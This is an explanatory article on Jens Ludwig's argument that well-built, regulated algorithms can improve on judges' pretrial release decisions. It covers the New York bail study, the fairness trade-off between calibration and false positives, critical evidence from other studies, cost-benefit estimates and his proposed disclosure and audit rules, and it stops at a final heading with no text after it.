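# Jens Ludwig's case for regulated algorithms in high-stakes public decisions

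## What Ludwig argues, and about which decisions

Jens Ludwig is an economist at the University of Chicago who studies crime and what governments do about it. Much of his work over the past decade concerns algorithms used in public decisions. These are statistical rules that turn facts about a person into a prediction that an official can consider. His main example is the decision whether to jail or release someone awaiting trial. Ludwig argues that a well-built algorithm can improve on judges' unaided decisions, that many of the algorithms now used in American courts are poor, and that better rules for the people who build and buy them could change that.

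Ludwig moved to Chicago from Georgetown University in 2007. That autumn someone shot and killed Amadou Cisse, a doctoral student in chemistry, about a block from Ludwig's office. In a public lecture, Chicago Booth's *Think Better with Jens Ludwig* (2025), Ludwig recalled that the killing led to the creation of the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which he directs. A National Academy of Sciences report had just reviewed the research on preventing gun violence and, according to Ludwig, had come up with nothing. He and his colleagues Roseanna Ander and Harold Pollack set up the lab to do research and development for government. Chicago alone spends about $20 billion a year, and they reasoned that helping the city spend that money better was the way to have an effect at scale.

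Ludwig has done nearly all his work on algorithms with co-authors. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists more than a dozen articles on the subject since 2015 with Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist now at MIT, and most of them are also with Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell. The three also wrote a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* piece for managers and officials on using machine learning for social problems. With the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Ludwig wrote a 2019 *Boston Globe* opinion piece on discrimination and algorithms.

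In 2026 the University of Chicago founded the Bike Shop @UChicago, a laboratory for "algorithmic public policy" led by Ludwig and funded with $20 million from the donors Thomas and Susan Dunn. Mullainathan leads a sister laboratory at MIT. The name comes from Steve Jobs's description of computers as bicycles for the mind. The Bike Shop is meant to build tools that extend human judgment, an aim that the university's announcement, *$20 million gift launches lab at Harris School*, contrasts with the usual one of getting machines to do what people already do. One of its first projects looks for ways to help police officers with the decisions they face during a shift, and another would give teachers a map of what confuses their students. None of the four projects the university named concerns pretrial release, the subject on which Ludwig made his reputation in this field. He also continues his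 older research on policing. *Policy Evaluation Beyond Significance Testing* (Chau, Cook and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, examines Chicago's contract for the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter.

### The pretrial release decision

After an arrest in the United States, the defendant must appear before a judge within 24 to 48 hours. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) describe the judge's options in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*: release the defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions such as a location-monitoring device, require money as security (bail), or refuse release. Prosecutors make recommendations, but the judge decides.

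The judge's legal grounds are limited to the risk of failure to appear, meaning that the defendant misses a required court date, and the risk that the defendant will harm the public while free. Guilt is decided later. State laws differ on which of these risks counts, and New York's tells judges to look at failure to appear.

Jail at this stage harms the defendant. In *Man vs Machine Learning*, a talk at TEDxPennsylvaniaAvenue, Ludwig said the average stay was two to three months or longer. In a 2018 talk at Google, quoted by Chicago Booth Review, he said two to four months, and asked the audience to imagine what that does to someone's job prospects and family. Judges decide whether to jail or release a defendant millions of times a year. American jails hold over 700,000 people at any one time, according to *AI and Criminal Justice*, Chicago Humanities' notice for another of his talks, though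 that count includes people serving short sentences. A judge can also err by releasing a defendant who goes on to commit a serious crime.

Ludwig focuses on pretrial release, among all the decisions a court makes, because of a distinction he drew early on with Kleinberg and other colleagues, in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015). They compared two people who both care about rain. One is thinking of paying for a rain dance and needs to know whether dances cause rain. The other is thinking of taking an umbrella and needs to know only the chance of rain. They complained that economists study the first kind of problem and neglect the second. Pretrial release looks like the second kind. Everyone already knows that jail prevents a defendant from skipping court, so the judge needs only to predict how likely the defendant is to skip it if released.

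In sentencing, a judge considers the risk of re-offending, but also how culpable the defendant is, whether the defendant shows remorse and what punishment society thinks the crime deserves. A forecast of re-offending therefore covers only part of the decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that this makes prediction tools less suitable for sentencing than for decisions about release before trial.

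### How a risk assessment tool is made

A risk assessment tool is a statistical rule that uses facts about a person to predict the chance of some outcome. Its builders start with training data, a large set of past cases in which they know both the facts at the time of arrest and what the defendant later did. They then make several choices.

The designers of a risk assessment tool choose the outcome to predict, such as failure to appear in court, re-arrest for any offense, or re-arrest for violence. They also choose the predictors. Most tools use the current charge, prior criminal record and age, and some add gender, employment or length of residence in the area. Finally, the designers set the objective function, which is the exact goal the rule has to meet, including how heavily each kind of wrong prediction counts.

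A computer then runs a training algorithm over the whole file and searches for the rule that does best by that objective. What comes out is a second, much simpler algorithm, the one a court uses. In the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, the training step is a logistic regression. It finds a weight *b* for each predictor *x*, and the predicted chance of the outcome is

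p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

so that a larger weighted sum always means a higher risk, between 0 and 1. Newer machine-learning methods drop the fixed formula and can pick up combinations of facts that no analyst thought to specify. They can also pick up accidents of one particular file, which is why builders train the rule on one part of the data and check it on another part that the training step never touched.

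In his talk, Ludwig uses film reviews to illustrate why someone would learn a rule from cases instead of having experts write it down. Computer scientists wanted a program that could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. When programmers listed the words they expected in each kind, the program got about 60 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose to about 95 percent when they had the computer identify the words that distinguished them, using reviews with known star ratings. People are bad at explaining how they do things they find easy. Courts have much poorer data than the film reviews provided, however, and nobody predicts missed court dates nearly as accurately.

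Not every tool used in the courts is built this way. The design of COMPAS, a commercial product that predicts re-offending, relies heavily on human judgment about which factors matter, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not count it as machine learning.

In the last step, the builders usually convert the predicted chance into a score, and a table matches ranges of scores to recommendations to release, release with conditions, or not release. Data alone can't determine the cutoffs, because someone has to decide how many missed court dates to accept in order to keep a given number of people out of jail. The builders, a government agency, or both together make that decision. The judge sees the recommendation, and perhaps the score, and can ignore both.

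### Calibration and false positives

Arguments about whether such a tool is fair depend on two measures that sound alike. A tool is calibrated if people with the same score have the same rate of the predicted outcome, whatever their group. Its false positive rate is the share of people labelled high risk among those who do not have that outcome. The two measures can lead to very different conclusions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a court releases 100 people from each of two groups, and the tool rates each person's risk of failing to appear as high or low.

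| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 50 | 20 |
| … who miss court | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| People with a low score | 50 | 80 |
| … who miss court | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| People who appear in court | 60 | 72 |
| … whom the tool had scored high | 20 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, so a high score means a 60 percent chance of missing court in either group. But among people who would have come to court, those in group A are three times as likely as those in group B to be labelled high-risk. Among people who do miss court, the tool had given a low score to 25 percent in group A and 57 percent in group B.

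The builders could lower A's false positive rate by moving some of its high scorers into the low band, but then a low score would mean a greater risk in A than in B, and the tool would no longer be calibrated. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan, and separately the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that if two groups differ in how often the outcome happens, a calibrated tool cannot equalise both kinds of error between them unless it predicts perfectly. The same limit applies to a human judge's predictions.

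In the best-known attack on risk tools, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly marked white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. This is the pattern in the table. These errors burden the people the tool mislabels, but the pattern does not by itself show that the tool's builders did something wrong. Ludwig and Mullainathan put more weight on calibration, and they find that some deployed tools fail on that measure too.

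### The argument in four claims

Ludwig argues that an algorithm has to beat the decisions judges already make, which he thinks are often bad. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth, a difference Ludwig and Mullainathan treat as a matter of luck for the defendant. In the late 1970s, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down their predictions for 960 defendants, and the correlation with actual re-offending over the next 20 years was about 0.2. Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win. The New York figure bears most directly on pretrial release. The other two come from sentencing, and they are better evidence that judges are fallible than that bail decisions go wrong in some particular way.

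He next claims that algorithms can do better. Psychologists have compared statistical predictions with expert ones since the 1950s, and on average the statistical ones have been more accurate. A fixed rule also gives the same answer to the same case every time. It has no in-group to favor, though it can easily pick up bias from its training data. Ludwig, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and others studied New York's judges and found room for large gains.

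But Ludwig, unlike many enthusiasts for algorithms, considers them fragile. A builder who picks the wrong outcome to predict, or who never tests the rule against real decisions, can leave a court worse off than before. The record so far is discouraging. One review of 19 tools in correctional settings rated their predictive power "moderate at best", and some places that adopted tools gradually returned to their old pattern of decisions within a few years. Many critics take this record as proof that the whole approach is unsound, while Ludwig and Mullainathan blame "shoddy construction". Most of the dispute over his work is about which explanation is right.

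His remaining claim is that rules on the people who build and use algorithms determine which kind of algorithm a court ends up with. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) write in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that the benefits "do not happen automatically". An algorithm's faults should be easier to find and fix than a judge's, because an outsider can examine an algorithm in ways that nobody can examine a judge's mind, but only if the outsider has the right records.

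A reader can accept everything Ludwig says about judges and still doubt that a county government will write good rules or enforce them. His argument would give that reader little reassurance about the tools such a county will actually buy.

### The car and the vaccine

In public, Ludwig makes the case with comparisons. His TEDx talk opens in an emergency room, where a doctor friend overrode a worrying blood test because the patient was sitting calmly and eating watermelon. Half an hour later the patient's heart stopped. Ludwig suggests that judges can be distracted in the same way. He also contrasts the stack of manila folders they work from with the sophisticated machine learning Netflix uses to help them pick a film that evening.

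Ludwig ends the talk by arguing that the right question about machine learning in public policy is "not whether to adopt these new technologies but how". He compares machine learning to the car, asking the audience to imagine telling people in 1900 about a machine that would soon be a leading cause of death and do great damage to the environment. Few in the audience would conclude that the world should have done without cars.

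The comparison with the car supports regulation well enough, but it assumes what an argument for adoption needs to show, because the audience already knows that cars succeeded. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union who also spoke to Chicago Booth Review, preferred a comparison with the American railways of the nineteenth century, which had many train wrecks, and said it was "not foreordained" that algorithms would bring some big social benefit. Failure is also easier to notice in a car, whose owner knows the same morning that it will not start. A court may never know that its risk tool is useless because, as Ludwig and Mullainathan themselves complain, few agencies test a tool before they use it and buyers cannot judge what the vendor tells them.

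Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each brought large benefits at no net cost to the government, a "free lunch". They still called for more development and more careful evaluation rather than a rollout. In the talk that ends with the car story, Ludwig also warns that a well-meant tool can make the world worse and that skipping the tests would be a mistake. This puts him closer to critics such as Ben Green of the University of Michigan than the car story suggests. Green, whom Hendrix (2026) interviewed about his book on the subject in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, would judge an algorithm less by its accuracy than by what it does once people start using it.

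Ludwig's other comparison, with vaccines, is more useful than the one with cars, and the two are in tension. He told the magazine that a vaccine is one clearly defined thing, whereas "AI" covers a collection of tools that vary enormously in quality. The challenge is to get "more of the good ones and fewer of the bad ones". If he is right, public agencies still have to decide whether to use each tool. A county considering a particular product has to be able to reject it, much as a drug regulator can refuse one medicine without judging medicine in general.

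## How an algorithm was tested against New York's judges

The main evidence that an algorithm could improve on bail decisions comes from New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which Ludwig and Mullainathan co-wrote, compared the decisions of the city's judges with the predictions of an algorithm built for the study. The final article appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018. No court used the algorithm. The researchers worked from records of past cases, and most of their effort went into dealing with the fact that those records show what happened after each judge's decision but not what would have happened if the judge had decided differently.

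### The data and the prediction

The records covered 1,460,462 cases from arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. Nearly half never reached a release decision, mostly because the police had issued a ticket to appear in court or the case ended at the first hearing. That left 758,027 cases. The researchers set aside 203,338 of them for a final check, trained the algorithm on 80 percent of the rest and tested it on the remaining 110,938. Judges had released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date.

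The algorithm used facts the judge also had, chiefly the current charge and the defendant's record, including earlier missed court dates. Age was the only demographic fact it used. It was built with gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the results of many small trees of yes-or-no questions. Each new tree concentrates on the cases that the earlier ones predicted worst.

The algorithm predicted failure to appear in court, the one risk New York's judges were supposed to weigh, but Ludwig and his coauthors call this outcome "crime". Their abstract reports that crime could fall by up to 24.8 percent with no change in jailing rates, and a footnote explains that in the New York data "crime" means missing court. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily think the result means a quarter fewer robberies and assaults.

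### Outcomes that nobody observed

The algorithm predicted a 62.6 percent chance of missing court for the 1 percent of defendants it ranked riskiest. Judges released 48.5 percent of them, and 56.3 percent of those released actually missed court. The algorithm could therefore identify defendants who were very likely to miss court but whom judges were releasing.

A judge who released a high-risk defendant did not necessarily make a mistake, since the judge might have seen the risk and still thought jail too harsh. The records contain the judges' decisions but not the predictions behind them. A researcher also can't measure what would happen if the algorithm decided every case, because it would release some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. This is the selective labels problem. It is worse if judges jail people for good reasons that never reach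 the file. The paper's example is a gang tattoo. If judges jail everyone who has one, the young defendants they release will make the young defendants they jail look safer than they are.

To get around the problem, Ludwig and his co-authors compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. Within the same borough, courthouse, month and day of the week, they found no systematic difference between the defendants seen by lenient and strict judges. Comparing the two groups of judges is therefore like comparing a lenient and a strict policy applied to the same people.

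In an example with invented outcomes, two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 miss court. By jailing 100 more people, the strict judge prevents 23 missed court dates.

Next, the algorithm picks the 100 riskiest of the 900 defendants the lenient judge released, and those 100 are counted as jailed. Because all 900 actually went free, the records show whether each of them missed court. If 50 of those 100 did, 85 missed dates remain.

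| | Jailed | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 100 | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 200 | 800 | 112 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm's 100 riskiest | 200 | 800 | 85 |

The algorithm jails as many people as the strict judge, but with 27 fewer missed court dates. The comparison doesn't require guessing how anyone the lenient judge jailed would have behaved if released, because those people stay in jail throughout. It can only start from the lenient judge's decisions and add more people to jail until the total matches the strict judge's.

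The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. Only a third of the extra defendants jailed by the stricter group came from the riskiest 12 percent, though all of them would have if those judges had jailed in order of risk. The rest came from across the whole risk range, including people with little risk of missing court. The stricter group's extra jailing cut missed court dates by 9.9 percent. Jailing by the algorithm's ranking would have achieved the same cut with an increase in jailing of 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6, or a cut of 20.1 percent with the full 6.6.

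The comparison also assumes that the lenient judges were not unusually good at reading people. If they were, the algorithm would be getting credit for their skill, since it starts from the group they had already screened. Ludwig and his coauthors tested this by training a new algorithm only on the lenient judges' released defendants and using it to predict the outcomes of people whom stricter judges had released. Its predictions were about right, which one would not expect if the lenient judges were unusually skilled.

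### The simulated gains

The figures people usually quote come from a more ambitious exercise, in which the algorithm's ranking replaces the judges' decisions altogether. The algorithm therefore also releases people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes for these people using the outcomes of released defendants with similar files.

With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear fell by 24.7 percent. With the same number of failures to appear, the share of defendants in jail fell from 26.4 percent to about 15.4 percent, a drop of roughly 42 percent. A simple logistic regression also beat the judges, but the newer method's gains were about 25 percent larger.

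Ludwig and his coauthors then tested how wrong the filled-in outcomes would have to be to overturn the result. In their worst case, once the algorithm releases more people at a given level of risk than the most lenient judges did, every additional person misses court. Even then, failures to appear fell by 14.4 percent, or the jailed share by 18.5 percent. This is reassuring about the missing outcomes, but the estimates also rest on another large assumption, that judges always follow the algorithm's recommendations. The researchers wrote that only experimental pilots could show the actual effect.

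### Omitted payoff bias

A judge might do worse than an algorithm at predicting missed court dates because the judge also has other aims, such as keeping violent people off the street. Ludwig and his coauthors use the term "omitted payoff bias" for the error of evaluating a decision by one outcome when the decision-maker properly cares about several. They chose to study bail partly because the law allows judges only a few aims in those decisions.

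They first looked at re-arrest and found that, with the jail population held constant, the algorithm trained on missed court dates also reduced re-arrests by 11.1 percent, re-arrests for violent crime by 15 percent, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 percent. When they trained it on those three offenses instead, re-arrests for them fell by 57.3 percent but missed court dates fell by only 3.4 percent, which shows that a tool's effects depend heavily on which outcome its builders choose.

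All of these re-arrest figures are for an unchanged number of people in jail. They don't establish that New York could have jailed 42 percent fewer people without more re-arrests, because that result holds only missed court dates constant. In a second dataset, covering 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009, an algorithm predicted either kind of failure, a missed court date or a re-arrest. The simulated gains were smaller but still large, with 18.8 percent fewer failures for the same number of people in jail, or 24.5 percent fewer people in jail for the same number of failures.

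The racial results are less simple than the abstract suggests. The algorithm had no information about race, but under its ordinary ranking the Black share of the jail population rose slightly, from 57.3 to 59.8 percent, while the Hispanic share fell from 31.6 to 30.2 percent. The researchers then ranked defendants separately within each racial and ethnic group, which let them hold the Black and Hispanic shares at the judges' levels and still reduce failures to appear by 24.6 percent. Releasing every group at the same rate lowered the Black share to 48.8 percent and reduced failures to appear by 23 percent. These constraints therefore made the algorithm only slightly less accurate. But the versions that reduced disparities explicitly used race to decide whom to jail, which a court would have to be willing to do.

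Judges may also care about things that aren't in any file, such as whether jail would cost someone a job. The authors have only indirect evidence on this, from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that gave bail guidelines to half of a group of 16 judges. The judges who received the guidelines changed their decisions, and the authors reason that they would have ignored the guidelines if they had already been balancing everything they cared about. This inference is weak because a judge may follow official guidelines out of deference.

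### Noise, or a different rule for each judge

To find out why judges were misranking defendants, the researchers trained another algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. Following its predictions would achieve the same 9.9 percent cut in missed court dates with 4.7 points of extra jailing, compared with the judges' 6.6. The algorithm wasn't trained on who misses court, so its advantage must come from leaving out whatever made judges depart from their usual practice. The researchers concluded that what judges see that isn't in the file, perhaps a defendant's manner or clothes, adds "noise, not signal".

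A study of bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, supports part of this account and complicates the rest. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates on whether to release someone without requiring cash up front. For 17 of the magistrates, a short decision tree reproduced at least 85 percent of the decisions, though the trees differed between magistrates. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time.

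This is more evidence that what happens to a defendant depends on who is on duty, but the variation looks less like random noise than like 21 fairly stable policies. The 85 percent figure also leaves out about 18 percent of cases, which no good simple rule could explain. When Manchanda and colleagues read a sample of 100 of these, they found errors on the forms, but also charges in other counties and details such as how brutal an assault had been. So some of what the New York researchers treat as noise may be information of this kind. The Texas study does not show whether this information improved the decisions, because the researchers did not compare them with what defendants later did.

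### Findings on the other side

The New York result does not hold for every tool. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on algorithms and judicial decisions and found comparisons between the two "mixed".

The most awkward result for Ludwig concerns the Public Safety Assessment, the Arnold Ventures tool. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared its recommendations with the decisions of judges who did not see them. The recommendations misclassified cases at a higher rate, produced more false positives, and included cash bail when it was not needed. The same research included the first randomized field trial of a risk tool in court, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, and their decisions were no more or less accurate than decisions made without them.

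The New York algorithm outperformed judges without being much more accurate than existing pretrial tools. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a person who goes on to have the outcome than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and the New York algorithm scored about 71 percent. In one systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, six existing tools, including the Public Safety Assessment, scored between 64 and 73 percent. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different outcomes in different places. Still, it suggests that whether a tool improves on judges' decisions depends heavily on how good the local judges are and where officials set the cutoffs, and that a county can't assume a reasonably accurate tool will outperform its own judges.

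Ashesh Rambachan, an MIT economist who has also written with Ludwig, reanalyzed the New York data in 2024, making fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 percent of them made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. An algorithm did better than the judges when it decided only the cases where those mistakes occurred. When it decided every case, the result was ambiguous and depended on how one weighs missed court dates against time in jail. Courthouse News reported the estimate as meaning that algorithms would be 20 percent more accurate, but it is a share of judges, not a measure of how much accuracy would improve.

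Rambachan's result supports the claim that many judges make avoidable errors. It gives much less support to replacing judges' ranking of defendants entirely, which is what the headline figures are based on. The trial of the Public Safety Assessment is better evidence of what courts get from the tools they already have, because it tested one in use.

### The free lunch

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, took the New York simulation as the starting point for a broader claim about value for money. They used a measure called the marginal value of public funds, which divides the benefit to the people a policy affects by its net cost to the government:

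MVPF = ΔW / (ΔE − ΔC)

ΔW is what those people would pay for the policy's effects, ΔE is what the government spends on it, and ΔC is what the government saves as a result. If a hypothetical policy is worth $10 million to the public, costs $4 million to run and saves the government $2 million, the ratio is 5. If it saves $3.9 million instead, the ratio is 100. Once the savings reach $4 million, there is no net cost to divide by, and economists record the value as infinite, provided the public gains something. An infinite value therefore means that a policy pays for itself, though its benefit to the public may be small.

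For New York, the authors assumed that judges using an algorithm would achieve a quarter of the simulated reduction in jailing, or about 1,000 fewer detentions a year. An average stay on Rikers Island, the city's main jail complex, lasted 115 days and cost about $1,500 a day. They counted only a fifth of that cost as savings to the city, or $34,500 for each person kept out of jail and $34.5 million in all. They estimated that building and introducing the algorithm would cost $4 million. On these figures, it would pay for itself by preventing about 116 detentions a year.

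That leaves a wide margin for error, but the savings are still an assumption. The paper notes that staffing at Rikers hardly changed as its population plummeted, and a jail saves little by holding fewer people if it keeps all its staff. The paper also assumes that the public loses nothing from the extra releases. This assumption rests on the simulation's constant rate of missed court dates and would fail if re-arrests rose enough.

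They made similar calculations for three other uses of algorithms.

| Use | Benefit to the people affected | Government saving | Cost of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release, New York | $3.2 million a year to defendants | $34.5 million a year | $4 million |
| Choosing workplaces for safety inspections | $844 million from at least 15,934 fewer serious injuries | $209.3 million in tax revenue | Assumed to be at most tens of millions |
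| Choosing Medicare patients for heart tests | Fewer needless tests, with no price attached | $4.8 billion a year | Assumed to be at most hundreds of millions |
| Placing students in college courses | $150 per student | $230 per student | $140 per student |

All four values are infinite, but the evidence behind them is uneven. Only the college figures come from a randomized trial, and that trial is weak evidence on whether algorithms beat human judgment, because the algorithm replaced a placement test. The heart-test estimate doesn't account for whether doctors would follow the algorithm, and it assumes a stricter standard for when a test is worth its cost.

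Ludwig and colleagues think such large returns are plausible because officials often put cases in the wrong order, so a better ranking helps even with the same budget, and because software can be copied without losing quality, as social programs do when they grow. But they picked their examples, and 19 of the 130 policies in a public library of these calculations also have infinite values. They say it would be premature to claim that algorithms do better on average.

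They compare their calculations to the small pilot study of class sizes in Indiana that led Tennessee to run a large randomized trial. In their view, promising results justify paying for a proper test before any government installs the tools widely. Even a tool that passes such a test in New York might not suit a smaller place. A suburb such as Scarsdale has too few defendants to recover the $4 million cost of building a tool, so it would need one that many suburbs could share. Little is known about how well a risk tool built in one place predicts in another.

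## Why many tools fail, and the rules he proposes

A county thinking of buying a risk tool usually can't tell whether it works. In 2021, Ludwig and Mullainathan made this central to their explanation of why so many tools in American courts were no more accurate than the people using them, or had no effect. Builders made technical mistakes, including omitted payoff bias and neglect of the selective labels problem. These mistakes persisted because nobody made the builders fix them and no rule stopped agencies from installing bad tools.

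### Sellers, buyers and untested tools

Many agencies buy their tools from outside vendors, who know more about the product than the buyer and may have different goals. Ludwig and Mullainathan say vendors often start from the wrong problem. For example, an agency with a limited number of places in a job programme may get a tool that ranks people by their risk of committing a crime. The agency needs to know whom the programme would help most, and the people at highest risk may not be the ones who benefit.

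Even when a tool addresses the right problem, few vendors test it properly before an agency starts using it. A test that ignores selective labels can make an inaccurate tool look effective.

In their 2019 paper on discrimination, Kleinberg and colleagues describe agencies that have paid to install a system and then depend on its vendor for updates, which tempts the vendor to charge high prices. Agencies short of money go without the updates, so their tools make what the researchers Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions", based on data from a time when conditions were different.

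Nobody has a full count of the tools in use, because American courts and police mostly report them voluntarily. By 2021, more than 66 million people lived in places that used Arnold Ventures' Public Safety Assessment, and courts in 28 states used some algorithm in sentencing.

This diagnosis fits a secretive company with a poor product better than it fits the Public Safety Assessment. Arnold Ventures volunteers information about where courts use that tool, yet the tool did not make judges more accurate in the randomized trial. Ludwig and Mullainathan also complain that builders think too little about how judges will use a prediction, which may explain why. If so, better purchasing rules alone would not have changed the trial's result.

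### The proposed rules

Ludwig made his proposals in two papers and in interviews, and they add up to seven rules.

| Rule | Failure it answers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the training data and a record of the design choices | Nobody can reconstruct why a tool treats a group badly | 2019 paper |
| State the objective function | A tool predicts something other than what the court cares about | 2019 paper |
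| Let outsiders run the tool with changed inputs | Reading the code does not reveal what the tool will do | 2019 paper |
| Audit outcomes by group | Biased predictions go unnoticed | 2021 paper |
| Evaluate the tool before deployment | Agencies install tools that do not work | 2021 paper |
| Refuse trade secrecy in public purchasing | Buyers and defendants cannot examine the tool | Interviews |
| Build in-house or through nonprofits | Agencies depend on vendors with other interests | Interviews |

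The rule about changed inputs is needed because nobody can work out everything an algorithm will do by reading it, so an examiner has to run it. The examiner could submit the same defendant twice, changing only one fact, and see how much the score changes. An outsider could also use the stored training data to train a new algorithm. If the new one predicts much better, the original builder either did poor work or weakened the tool on purpose.

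In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, including Ludwig, gave these disclosure rules a theoretical basis. In their model, the best way to regulate private builders who may want to discriminate is to require disclosure and leave training otherwise unrestricted. With disclosure, using algorithms always produces less discrimination than leaving every decision to people. The result doesn't cover accuracy, so a tool could reduce discrimination and still predict too poorly to be worth buying.

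Disclosure rules can allow formulas too complex for most people to read. In a study of consumer lending, *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) found that complex models worked better for both the lender and the regulator than simple, fully transparent ones, when the regulator checked them with explanation tools suited to the context. But a defendant has a stronger claim to an explanation than a loan applicant does, and Ludwig and Mullainathan agree that a court cannot justify jailing someone by calling the algorithm a complicated black box.

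An outcome audit compares a tool's predictions with what happened. It should do this separately for each group, because in Kentucky, Black and white defendants with the same score on the Public Safety Assessment had different rates of missed court dates and re-arrest. These differences did not always favor the same group. An audit can also cover decisions. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure "unjustified" disparities, intended or not, such as an employer's preference for one group over similarly qualified members of another. In a bail court, the equivalent would be jailing defendants from one group more often than defendants from another who pose the same risk. A court could check its judges for this disparity as well as its tools.

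In their 2021 paper, Ludwig and Mullainathan compare algorithms with medicines to argue for evaluation before deployment. The Food and Drug Administration requires randomized trials of new drugs and devices, they write, but nobody requires anything similar of algorithms. They overstate the requirement for devices, many of which the agency clears because they resemble one already on sale. Researchers have run a trial of a pretrial tool, so such a trial is feasible, and it tests the judge and the tool together. Ludwig and Mullainathan don't say who should run these trials or how well a tool would have to do to pass.

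In his interview with Chicago Booth, Ludwig warned against governments buying algorithms "the same way we procure phones for the police department", and said they should not accept intellectual property as a company's reason for refusing to explain its algorithm. He suggested that one solution is to rely less on private companies and more on in-house or nonprofit development. This advice favors organisations like his own Crime Lab, which builds such tools. It is also hard for many agencies to follow, since they buy tools because they lack the staff to build and maintain their own.

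### Why an algorithm is easier to question than a person

American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a requirement that burdens one group more than others without adequate justification.

Discrimination can be hard to prove against a person. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a woman who sues a real estate company that has hired few women. The company says it preferred the men because they had more work experience, and she says it made up this reason afterwards. The managers may lie in court, or they may not know why they preferred one applicant to another.

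Suppose instead that the company had used an algorithm. The woman's lawyers obtain the training data and the rule, and learn that the company had chosen to predict sales in an employee's first year. Their expert tries predicting sales over two years and finds that women are no longer at a disadvantage and that total sales would hardly change. The company would then struggle to defend its choice. The lawyers could also compare the choice with the company's records. A company that claims to care most about punctuality will look dishonest if it has never considered it in promotions.

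When the authors talk about holding humans accountable, they mean that the people who choose the outcome, the predictors, the training data and the training procedure have to answer for the rule that follows mechanically from those choices. A designer who chose to predict arrests for minor offenses would have to explain why, and couldn't blame the computer. The same would be true of a county that bought the tool and approved its cutoffs.

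The argument is weaker for bail than for hiring. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause forbids disparate treatment but not disparate impact, which only some civil rights statutes cover. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row in Georgia presented statistics showing that the state used the death penalty more often when the offender was Black and the victim white. The Supreme Court demanded proof of discrimination in his own case. A defendant with excellent evidence that a risk tool burdens one group may therefore have no legal claim if no one intended that effect.

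### Splitting a disparity into its causes

Suppose a tool gives one group a higher average risk score than another. In an appendix to the 2019 paper's preprint, Kleinberg and colleagues divide such a gap into the effects of three design choices and a remainder. They use job applicants, but the arithmetic is the same for defendants. Let D(v) be the difference between the two groups' averages of any quantity v. Then

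D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

Here f is the outcome that really matters, and g is the outcome the builders chose to measure. The ideal prediction of g from the limited facts in the file is h, and t is the score from the rule that the training actually produced. With invented numbers, the gap might build up like this:

| Quantity | Gap between the groups | What the increase comes from |
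|---|---|---|
| f: re-offending | 4 points | The remainder (4) |
| g: re-arrest | 7 points | Choice of outcome (3) |
| h: ideal prediction of re-arrest from the file | 9 points | Choice of predictors (2) |
| t: the tool's score | 10 points | Training procedure (1) |

In this example, re-arrest exaggerates the gap in re-offending because police watch one group more closely. The file also leaves out facts that would distinguish low-risk members of that group, and the training adds a little more error. A design choice can also narrow the gap, in which case its share of the gap is negative. The authors call the remainder structural disadvantage, meaning differences that existed before the tool's designers started work. It isn't the designers' mistake, though a government may still want to address it.

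The equation holds for any tool because the terms on the right cancel out. How useful it is depends on how well those terms can be measured, and nobody observes true re-offending. An auditor can measure the final 10 points and see how the gap changes with a different outcome or more predictors. But separating the first 4 points from the next 3 requires a judgment about how closely arrests track crime, which is what much of the dispute over risk tools is about.

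### When a tool blind to race is less fair

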